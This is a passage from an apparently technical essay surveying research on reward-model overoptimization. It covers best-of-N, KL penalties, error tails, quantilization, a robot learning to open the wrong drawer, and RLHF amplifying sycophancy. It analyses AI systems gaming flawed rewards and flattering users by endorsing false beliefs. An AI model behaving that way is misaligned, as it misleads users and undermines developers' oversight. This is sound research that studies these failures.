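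Real rewards may seldom behave like this, but a developer who tested up to 50 candidates would see no sign of the collapse beyond that number. Maier and colleagues are therefore right on the narrower point that the peak in a sample is reliable only for optimization strengths that the sample covers.

A more recent method gives up on finding the peak and plans for the worst. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the designer knows the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward across the situations that some reference policy visits. They then look for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with that correlation. If we scale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the improvement in true reward over that policy is at least

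r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²),

where g is the improvement in the proxy and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. The first term credits the proxy's gain in proportion to its reliability. The second charges for changes in behaviour that the proxy's gain doesn't account for.

If the reference policy in the three-option example chooses at random, r is the cosine of the angle, or about 0.65. The method would then split its choices about equally between the second and third options, for an expected true value of 0.60, the same as early stopping. It therefore gives up as much true value as early stopping does when the proxy happens to favour the right option.

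Liu and colleagues' methods had better worst-case returns in five test environments than the earlier method they build on, which penalizes departures from the reference policy without considering the worst case. But the designer still has to supply the correlation, and the guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits. The correlation contains no information about other situations, such as snake farming when nobody in the reference data farms snakes, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

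Developers of language models also use early stopping. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes indicators used to halt training before true quality collapses. The geometry may be a poor guide to when that collapse will happen, since training a language model is probably nothing like following the steepest route through a polytope, according to another comment under the blog post.

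## A reward model that is accurate on average and wrong in rare cases

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on held-out human judgements. But a reward model can be accurate on average and still make large errors about answers that rarely appear in the data. If it overrates those answers, strong optimization makes them common.

Suppose a language model answers a maths question many times, and 0.1 per cent of its answers are a fluent proof with a hidden mistake, which has a true reward of −5. The true rewards of the other answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores those answers perfectly, but it gives the flawed proof a score of 5 because its trainers never noticed such mistakes. It overrates the flawed proof by 10, so its average error is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. The table shows what happens under best-of-N.

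| Candidates drawn (N) | Chance of drawing at least one flawed proof | Average true reward of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −4.97 |

Only about one ordinary answer in 3.5 million scores above 5, so the flawed proof is chosen almost every time it is among the candidates. The earlier guarantee that full optimization loses at most 2e still holds, but e must bound the error for every policy. For a policy that always gives the flawed proof, the error is 10, not 0.01.

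### How much of the world the data must cover

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an *error-regret mismatch*, meaning that the reward model has a low average error but the policy that is best according to it has high regret. The paper examines which training data rule out this mismatch.

A distribution D gives each combination of situation and action its share of the data. The reward model's error is its average absolute difference from the true reward over D, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. D is *safe* for an error ε and a regret L if fully optimizing any reward model with an error of at most ε gives a regret below L.

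The positive theorem is that if D includes every combination of situation and action, however rarely, it is safe for some ε above zero. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a condition that is sufficient:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min D · L,

where R is the true reward, J is the true return and min D is the share of the rarest combination. The rarest combination matters because the reward model's whole error could be concentrated there, where it would be as large as ε/min D. The condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

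If the same choice comes up at every step, the discount factor and the ranges cancel, and the bound on ε becomes roughly 0.71 · min D · L. Suppose that the flawed proof is the rarest kind of answer in the example and that true rewards run from −5 to 5. Then ε would have to be below 0.00007 to guarantee a regret below 10 per cent. The reward model's error is 0.001, about 14 times too large. The requirement can't realistically be met for individual answers, because a hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^400 different answers. The rarest has a probability of at most 10^−400, and ε would have to be smaller still.

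By the negative theorem, data are unsafe for a given ε if some policy has a regret of at least L and everything it does makes up a share of less than ε in the data. A reward model can then be right about everything else and overrate this policy enough to make it look best. If ε is 0.01, for example, the policy's behaviour must make up less than 1 per cent of the data.

Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these will be very rare in the data. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose behaviour doesn't overlap, no data distribution is safe. If ε is 0.01, a hundred styles are enough, because a hundred separate styles can't all have more than a 1 per cent share of the data. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that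 designers can usually fix any single failure once they find it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Developers try to limit such failures with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts KL/λ from the reward, where KL is the divergence from the base policy and λ is the inverse temperature from before. Fluri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, a low enough error guarantees a better result than the base policy, provided the base policy can be improved and the data cover everything. But a mismatch is still possible at any fixed error. In RLHF, one is possible whenever every prompt has a bad answer that the base policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

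The KL penalty is weak against rare answers because, as an answer's base probability p shrinks, the possible error in its reward grows much faster than the penalty. A policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the base model, which is only 13.8 when p is one in a million. With an average error of 0.01, the reward model could overrate the same answer by as much as 10,000.

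These are worst-case results, which don't account for how likely training is to produce the bad reward model. They show that average accuracy cannot establish safety, but they don't show that typical reward models are unsafe. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A network that has learned to recognize bomb-making instructions may well recognize them with cat emojis too. Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test of whether a data distribution is safe when there is no penalty, but using it requires knowing the true reward.

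### True reward against distance from the base policy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimizing against ordinary reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

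The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in true reward closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-N: d·(α − η·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − η·log d)

The constants α and η depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α measures how quickly true reward rises at first, and η measures how strongly it later declines. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2η) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

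Larger proxies had a smaller η, so true reward declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher level, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. True reward depended only on how far the language model had moved from its base policy, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. This finding may depend on the training settings used.

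The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the declines occurred because the proxies were small and had limited data, without any human error. The paper says that real RLHF has a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between people's labels and what they want, and cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as one of the deeper difficulties. A misspecified human model would add to the decline these curves predict.

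Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for these methods, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

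Aouad and colleagues tested their square-root rule for the amount of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-N reached followed the rule closely. If the gain is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40 per cent.

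One version of the experiment made the labels noisily rational, which reversed about a third of them. The same trend appeared, with a slightly looser fit. This is good evidence that a reward model can tolerate many random mistakes, but the experiment didn't include systematic ones.

### Heavy and light tails

Whether a KL penalty works depends partly on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Bell curves are light-tailed, and power laws, which describe many financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

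If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. We can construct one by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of a reward above t to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average. The table shows the resulting KL divergence when the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is exp(−t) (light-tailed).

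| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, a policy needs less KL divergence to achieve the same gain in proxy reward if it uses rarer and more extreme outcomes. This works for a gain of any size, so limiting KL divergence does not bound the proxy reward.

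If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy must have almost the same average true reward. The enormous proxy reward then comes entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but they prove only that people end up no better off than with the base policy. That wouldn't count as harm by the definition Marklund and colleagues use.

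The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which may improve true reward as well. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Suppose a system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how extreme those errors are. Once the errors are extreme enough, it gets more reward by giving up quality than by exploiting errors less often, so they expect little or no gain in true reward.

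Their positive theorem assumes that the error and the true reward are both light-tailed, that they are independent, and that the true reward has no upper limit. As the KL penalty is relaxed, the average true reward then grows without limit. The bell curve shows why. If V and X are independent bell curves with a mean of 0, an answer with a proxy reward of u has an expected true reward of

u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

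If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, so optimizing the proxy never lowers the true reward.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the correlation between a measure and the goal. As selection gets stricter, the correlation goes to zero only very slowly if the error follows a bell curve, but it can become negative if the error follows a power law. The paper suggests that even with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than about the top half could be counterproductive.

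Kwa and colleagues then looked at two real reward models, one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 answers written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

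They also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored about 1.9 above the average answer, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in proxy reward. By the earlier formula σ√(2K), the same KL divergence could in principle yield a gain of about five standard deviations.

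This suggests that extreme errors were not easy to exploit in these two models, but it can't rule them out. The study measured the tail of the proxy reward, not of the error. If one answer in 100,000 were wildly overrated, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85 per cent chance of containing none. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

### Errors that depend on the answer

There is a puzzle here. If reward models have light-tailed errors, and light-tailed independent errors never make true reward fall, why did it fall in the earlier experiments? Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors were not independent of the true reward. (They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.)

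The flawed proof example shows how much it matters that the error is independent of the true reward. The reward model's error is never more than 10, so the error distribution has a very light tail, but every answer the model overrates is also very bad. Strong optimization therefore drives the true reward down to −5.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of true reward can cause trouble. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard bell curve. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with lucky errors, because excellent answers are much rarer than large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true reward levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre answers the better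 ones need less luck to reach a high score.)

Systematic human bias violates independence in a different way, because the error comes from features of the answer that people like for the wrong reasons. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the bias varies. Suppose the true reward and the error follow a joint bell curve, with standard deviations of 1 and s and a correlation of ρ. As the proxy reward rises, the expected true reward changes in proportion to

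(1 + ρ·s) / (1 + 2ρ·s + s²).

If s is below 1, this is positive for any correlation. So a bias never makes optimization counterproductive if it varies less than true quality and follows the same pattern among the best answers as among ordinary ones.

But a correlation that holds in the training data may fail at the extremes. The 2022 scaling study gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because longer answers in its training data tend to be better. Once answers are longer than those in the data, adding length may not improve them or may make them worse, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The study attributes most of the eventual decline in true reward to failures of this kind. Raters' bias towards agreement could cause a similar failure if agreeing with the user sometimes means giving a false answer.

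Light tails in the error distribution make extreme errors hard to exploit, but they don't help if the highest-ranked answers are ones that people misjudge. Sampling more answers from the base policy and plotting their scores can't detect this problem, because the plot doesn't show which high scores are deserved.

### Limiting how much any outcome can grow

A KL penalty limits only an average, so it can let a very rare outcome become millions of times as likely. *Quantilization* limits how much more likely any outcome can become. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to full optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might consist of actions a person would plausibly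 take.

A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of a base policy's actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy's average hidden harm is k, the quantilizer's average is therefore at most k/q. Expected harm grows by a factor of at most 10 when choosing from the top 10 per cent, and at most 100 when choosing from the top 1 per cent. This bound holds even if we don't know which actions have hidden harms.

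A quantilizer differs greatly from a KL limit in the heavy-tailed example. Making 1 per cent of rewards exceed 1,000 took a KL divergence of only 0.15, but it made such rewards ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely.

Quantilization also means that a reward model's average accuracy again limits how much can be lost. If the reward model's average absolute error under the base policy is ε, its average error under any policy within the limit is at most ε/q. By the 2e guarantee, the quantilizer loses at most 2ε/q compared with the best policy within the limit. In the example with the flawed proof, ε is 0.01, so a quantilizer that uses the top 10 per cent loses at most 0.2.

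| Policy | Share of flawed proofs | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | about 0 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1% | 1.69 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 10% | 1.93 |
| Random choice from the top 0.1% | nearly 100% | −5 |

The last row shows the main difficulty in choosing q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as we turn it, but also increases the risk until the system fails, possibly suddenly. When q is 0.1 per cent, the guarantee still holds, but it allows the flawed proofs to become 1,000 times as common, which is enough for every selected proof to be flawed.

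Best-of-N has a similar limit, since drawing N candidates can make an answer at most N times as likely. But the quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward possible for a given limit. Its true reward is also slightly higher here, at 1.93 for the top 1 per cent against 1.79 for best-of-100.

*When to use quantilization*, a blog post about Taylor's theorems, explains why nothing else offers a better guarantee against hidden costs. If a strategy makes some action more likely than the quantilizer would, all the hidden cost might be in that action. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action is the most exposed. According to the post, quantilization is worthwhile only if people don't often do the harmful thing themselves and some fairly common actions are much better than average. Otherwise, imitating people is safer or almost as good.

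The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are only ever bad. If some ordinary actions have enormous hidden benefits, a quantilizer might take those actions less often, and the resulting loss would have no limit. In that case, according to the post, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

A quantilizer gives up most of what a more capable system could offer, because it never does anything that the base policy wouldn't do. It also works poorly over many steps. If a system quantilizes each of ten successive actions at 10 per cent, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^10 times as likely as it is under the base policy. According to MIRI's summary of his work, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected reward. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors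 that are also quantilizers.

Choosing at random among high-scoring options suits problems where few of those options are bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that sees falsely high rewards in some states. The agent explores, then picks a random state whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If only a small fraction of all states are corrupt, its average regret is close to zero. An agent that went to the state with the highest observed reward could end up in a corrupt one every time.

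### Failures that grow during training

The usual sign of overoptimization is that true reward falls while the proxy rises. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that grew while the robot they were training became more successful. The robot had to open the middle drawer. A reward model called Robometer used images of each attempt to estimate whether it had succeeded.

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. In most other attempts, it made little progress. The table shows how these rates changed after training in simulation with different rewards. RoboReward-8B is another reward model, and the third reward is the simulator's record of whether the robot completed the task.

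| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. It scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. Most failed attempts made little progress and Robometer correctly gave them low scores, so the overall figure hid the problem.

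The noisy-rationality formula for optimization explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. When optimization is weak (small λ), an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer failures at similar rates. This can happen even if Robometer doesn't score wrong-drawer failures higher than successes. Under strong optimization, the outcomes with the highest scores become the most common, and in one set of experiments wrong-drawer failures then replaced successes.

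The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials of each policy, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3 per cent before training, 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer, and 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's record.

Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a test that developers can run before training. The developers let the untrained policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes and check whether any harmful type of outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The test was right in all nine of the main studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In one version of a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong block, which it did 69 per cent of the time after training, up from 20 per cent before.

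Weaker optimization only slowed the growth of these failures, and changing the reward worked better. After each simulated attempt, the researchers moved every object not mentioned in the instruction back to its original place, produced new images and had Robometer score those, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned extra reward. With this change, successes rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

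The test works well when a harmful outcome is already fairly common and someone knows to look for it, as with the wrong drawer. But if a failure occurs in only 0.1 per cent of attempts, as the flawed proof does, there is a 60 per cent chance that a sample of 512 attempts won't include it.

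## Raters who slightly favour answers that agree with the user

A language model is *sycophantic* if it endorses what the user believes or wants to hear when it should disagree. Sycophancy shows how a human bias can pass from raters' judgements into a reward model, and from there into a language model's behaviour.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the *Bradley-Terry model*, which is noisy rationality with two options and a β of 1. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

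P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This human model doesn't account for raters' tendency to favour agreement, so the reward model treats agreement as valuable in itself. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time when two answers are equally good, the only reward gap that fits is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 in favour of agreement.

A developer then optimizes a language model at inverse temperature λ, which multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.20·λ). The table shows how often the model then agrees with the user, if answers differ only in the ways listed. In the middle rows, the correcting answer is better, and raters' scores reflect this, apart from their bias towards agreement.

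| Starting point | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees 50% of the time, equal quality | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Agrees 50% of the time, correction better by 0.1 | 53% | 73% | 95% |
| Agrees 50% of the time, correction better by 0.3 | 48% | 27% | 5% |
| Agrees 1% of the time, equal quality | 1.2% | 7% | 81% |

In the first row, a 55 per cent preference becomes near-certain agreement, which does no harm because the answers are equally good. In the second row, people get worse answers, though never by more than 0.1 each. A uniform bias of this size can make an answer worse by at most 0.2, however hard the system optimizes, because a correction that is better by more than 0.2 still gets the higher reward. This is the 2e guarantee with an e of 0.1.

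That limit holds only if raters notice how much better the correction is. If they can't tell that the agreeing answer gives a dangerous dose of a drug, they will judge the two answers equal, and the 0.2 no longer limits the true loss.

How much optimization these changes take depends on what else varies. If answers differ only in whether they agree, even constant agreement has a KL divergence of only 0.69 from a base policy that agrees half the time. But suppose quality also varies, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and is independent of agreement. A λ of 10 then requires a KL divergence of about 50, and a λ of 30 about 450, mostly because the model also shifts towards higher-quality answers. At a KL divergence of 5.9, the upper bound for best-of-1,000, λ would be about 3.4 and the model would agree about 67 per cent of the time.

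### When optimization makes a behaviour more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for such changes. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer. Optimization changes the share of endorsing answers by

Cov(g, exp(λ·r)) / E[exp(λ·r)],

where the covariance and the average both run over the base policy's answers. The proof takes two lines. The optimized policy weights each answer by exp(λ·r), so its share of endorsing answers is E[g·exp(λ·r)] / E[exp(λ·r)]. Subtracting the old share, E[g], leaves the covariance on top.

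If the base policy endorses the belief with probability p, the change equals

p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / E[exp(λ·r)],

where m₁ is the average of exp(λ·r) among endorsing answers and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the first row of the table at λ = 10, m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and the overall average is 4.2. The change is 0.25 × 6.4 / 4.2, or 0.38, which takes the share from 50 to 88 per cent.

When the base policy almost never endorses the belief, the factor p·(1 − p) is close to zero, which Shapira and colleagues say effectively eliminates the amplification. That is true under weak optimization, but in the last row of the table, stronger optimization raises the model's rate of endorsement from 1 per cent to 81 per cent.

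When λ is small, exp(λ·r) is close to 1 + λ·r, and the change in p is roughly λ·p·(1 − p) times the difference between the average reward of endorsing answers and that of the others, so only the averages matter in this limit. The same rule applied to the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer.

Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest rewards, so it can reverse the effect of weak optimization. In an example that Shapira and colleagues construct, every endorsing answer has a reward of 1, while most corrections have a reward of 0 and a few have a much higher one. Suppose 5 per cent of corrections have a reward of 3. Corrections then average only 0.15, so weak optimization favours endorsement, whose share rises from 50 to 58 per cent at λ = 1. But at λ = 2 the high-reward corrections dominate and the share of endorsements drops to 26 per cent, and by λ = 5 it is below 0.1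 per cent. If the rewards were swapped, so that a few very persuasive endorsements had the highest reward, weak optimization would favour correction and strong optimization would favour endorsement.

Best-of-N follows a similar formula, but uses an answer's rank among the base policy's answers instead of its reward, so the size of the reward gap doesn't matter. If a developer draws ten equally good answers from a model that agrees with the user half the time, at least one will agree in 99.9 per cent of cases. The reward model will then give an agreeing answer the highest score, even if raters favoured agreement only slightly.

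### From a bias in comparisons to a gap in reward

Raters' preference for endorsement can show up only in comparisons between an answer that endorses the user's view and one that corrects it. It can be measured as the log-odds that a rater prefers the endorsing answer, averaged over all such pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, this average equals the difference between the average reward for endorsing answers and the average reward for correcting ones.

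The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer endorsement in most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten endorsing answers each beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then prefer endorsement in 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, because the crude answers' heavy losses outweigh the other answers' narrow wins. Very weak optimization therefore makes endorsement slightly rarer. But as optimization gets stronger, it soon removes the crude answers, and at λ = 1 the share of endorsing answers has already risen from 50 to 57 per cent.

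Real preferences seldom fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the theorem weakens when they don't. In one constructed case, the average log-odds favour endorsement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward model is sure to learn the bias if its average error on these pairs is small enough. For the 55 per cent bias, with all probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent, this guarantee requires an error below 1.8 percentage points.

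### What raters and reward models favour

The figure of 55 per cent is close to what researchers have measured. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer human raters had preferred. Any single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

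More recent evidence suggests that much of this preference for agreement is justified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user's claim was valid before counting agreement as a fault. They examined three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers judge helpfulness; Chatbot Arena, in which users of a public website vote; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Often both answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

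Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when users made correct factual claims. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate still exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because they share any misconception in the question. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, although the three datasets differ in many other ways.

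Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the reward model that agreement in general is good. In that case the raters have made no mistake, and the error comes from how the reward model generalizes. The study examined the labels without training a model on them, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

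Shapira and colleagues tested what reward models have learned by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, either as a suggested answer or as a challenge to a correct one. For each prompt, they had a language model generate 128 responses, telling it to endorse the user's position in half of them and correct it in the other half. They then scored the responses with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, responses that endorsed the mistaken belief had a higher average reward than those that corrected it.

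They next tried best-of-N with a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had scored endorsement higher than correction and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the link between optimization and sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the human bias behind it, because the instructions to endorse or correct also changed the style of the answers, and reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging tone. The researchers also didn't vary the raters' bias, so only a proof supports the step from that bias to the reward.

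A reward that favours correction on most prompts can explain why earlier results were mixed. Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. Best-of-N with up to 32 candidates made two kinds of sycophancy less common. During reinforcement learning, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and praised work they said they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this training, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

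To measure what a better reward model would have achieved, they also told a language model to defend common misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers for each. On the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth still selected a sycophantic answer about 25 per cent of the time. The Claude 2 reward model did so about 75 per cent of the time, even though truthful answers were often available.

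### Raters who are tired or distressed

A rater's temporary state could also bias the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose this affects 20 per cent of the labels and raises the preference for such answers in them by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then moves from 50 to 53 per cent, which creates a reward gap of 0.12. At a λ of 30, this gap raises the share of validating answers from 50 to 97 per cent.

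Hiring more raters would not remove a shift that always goes in the same direction, and neither would checking whether raters agree with one another if they all work under the same conditions. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. In an illustration from the paper, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent raters.

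This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that it happens in preference ranking, and the reports of strain they rely on come mainly from content moderation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) provides some evidence that ratings are unstable. It examines 44 cases in which the same person gave identical content clearly different scores, and classes 14 as constructed preferences, which people form only when asked. One person scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, probably through careless reading. But this kind of instability may well be random, and the Bradley-Terry model accounts for random errors. The hypothesis holds only if ratings drift in a consistent direction as raters become strained.

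### Penalizing agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the raters, they can try to cancel it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that keeps optimization from making a model more sycophantic than its base policy. Among all policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the lowest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that the developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty

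c = (1/λ)·log(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, or nothing if the formula gives a negative number. In the 55 per cent example, c is 0.20 at every λ, which exactly cancels the bias. When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on how hard the developer intends to optimize.

The developer has to know when the user is wrong and when an answer endorses the error. Endorsement can be hard to detect because it can be implicit, for instance when an answer selects only the facts that suit the user. Suppose a detector misses one in ten endorsing answers in the first row of the table. The penalty of 0.20 removes the advantage of the other nine, but the missed answers keep theirs. The model then endorses the user's belief 62 per cent of the time at λ = 10 and 98 per cent at λ = 30, where almost all the endorsements are ones the detector misses. A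 much larger penalty would eliminate the endorsements that the detector catches and cut the rate at λ = 10 to 43 per cent, but the rate at λ = 30 would stay at 98 per cent because the penalty never applies to the missed answers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors. They didn't test the penalty themselves, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement made best-of-N less sycophantic.

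Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using reward models' tendency to favour long answers. They trained a small language model with and without a length penalty. The largest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither figure. They attribute these changes to the penalty, which discourages hedging because hedging takes up space, and to reward models' existing preference for confident answers.

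Penalizing length did not strengthen every other bias. The model became no more likely to give up a correct answer when challenged, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Because the experiment penalized length, it doesn't show what a penalty on sycophancy would do. But length and sycophancy are related. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A developer who rewards brevity might therefore accidentally encourage models to side with users.

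A developer can easily miss such a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the test uses the true reward. The proof changes only the base policy and keeps the test data and both reward models the same, so the test scores don't change, but optimization leads to a good result with one base policy and a bad result with another. Developers can tell these cases apart by checking the optimized model's answers for changes in other features as well as in quality. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed reported enough to do this.

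### The update that OpenAI withdrew

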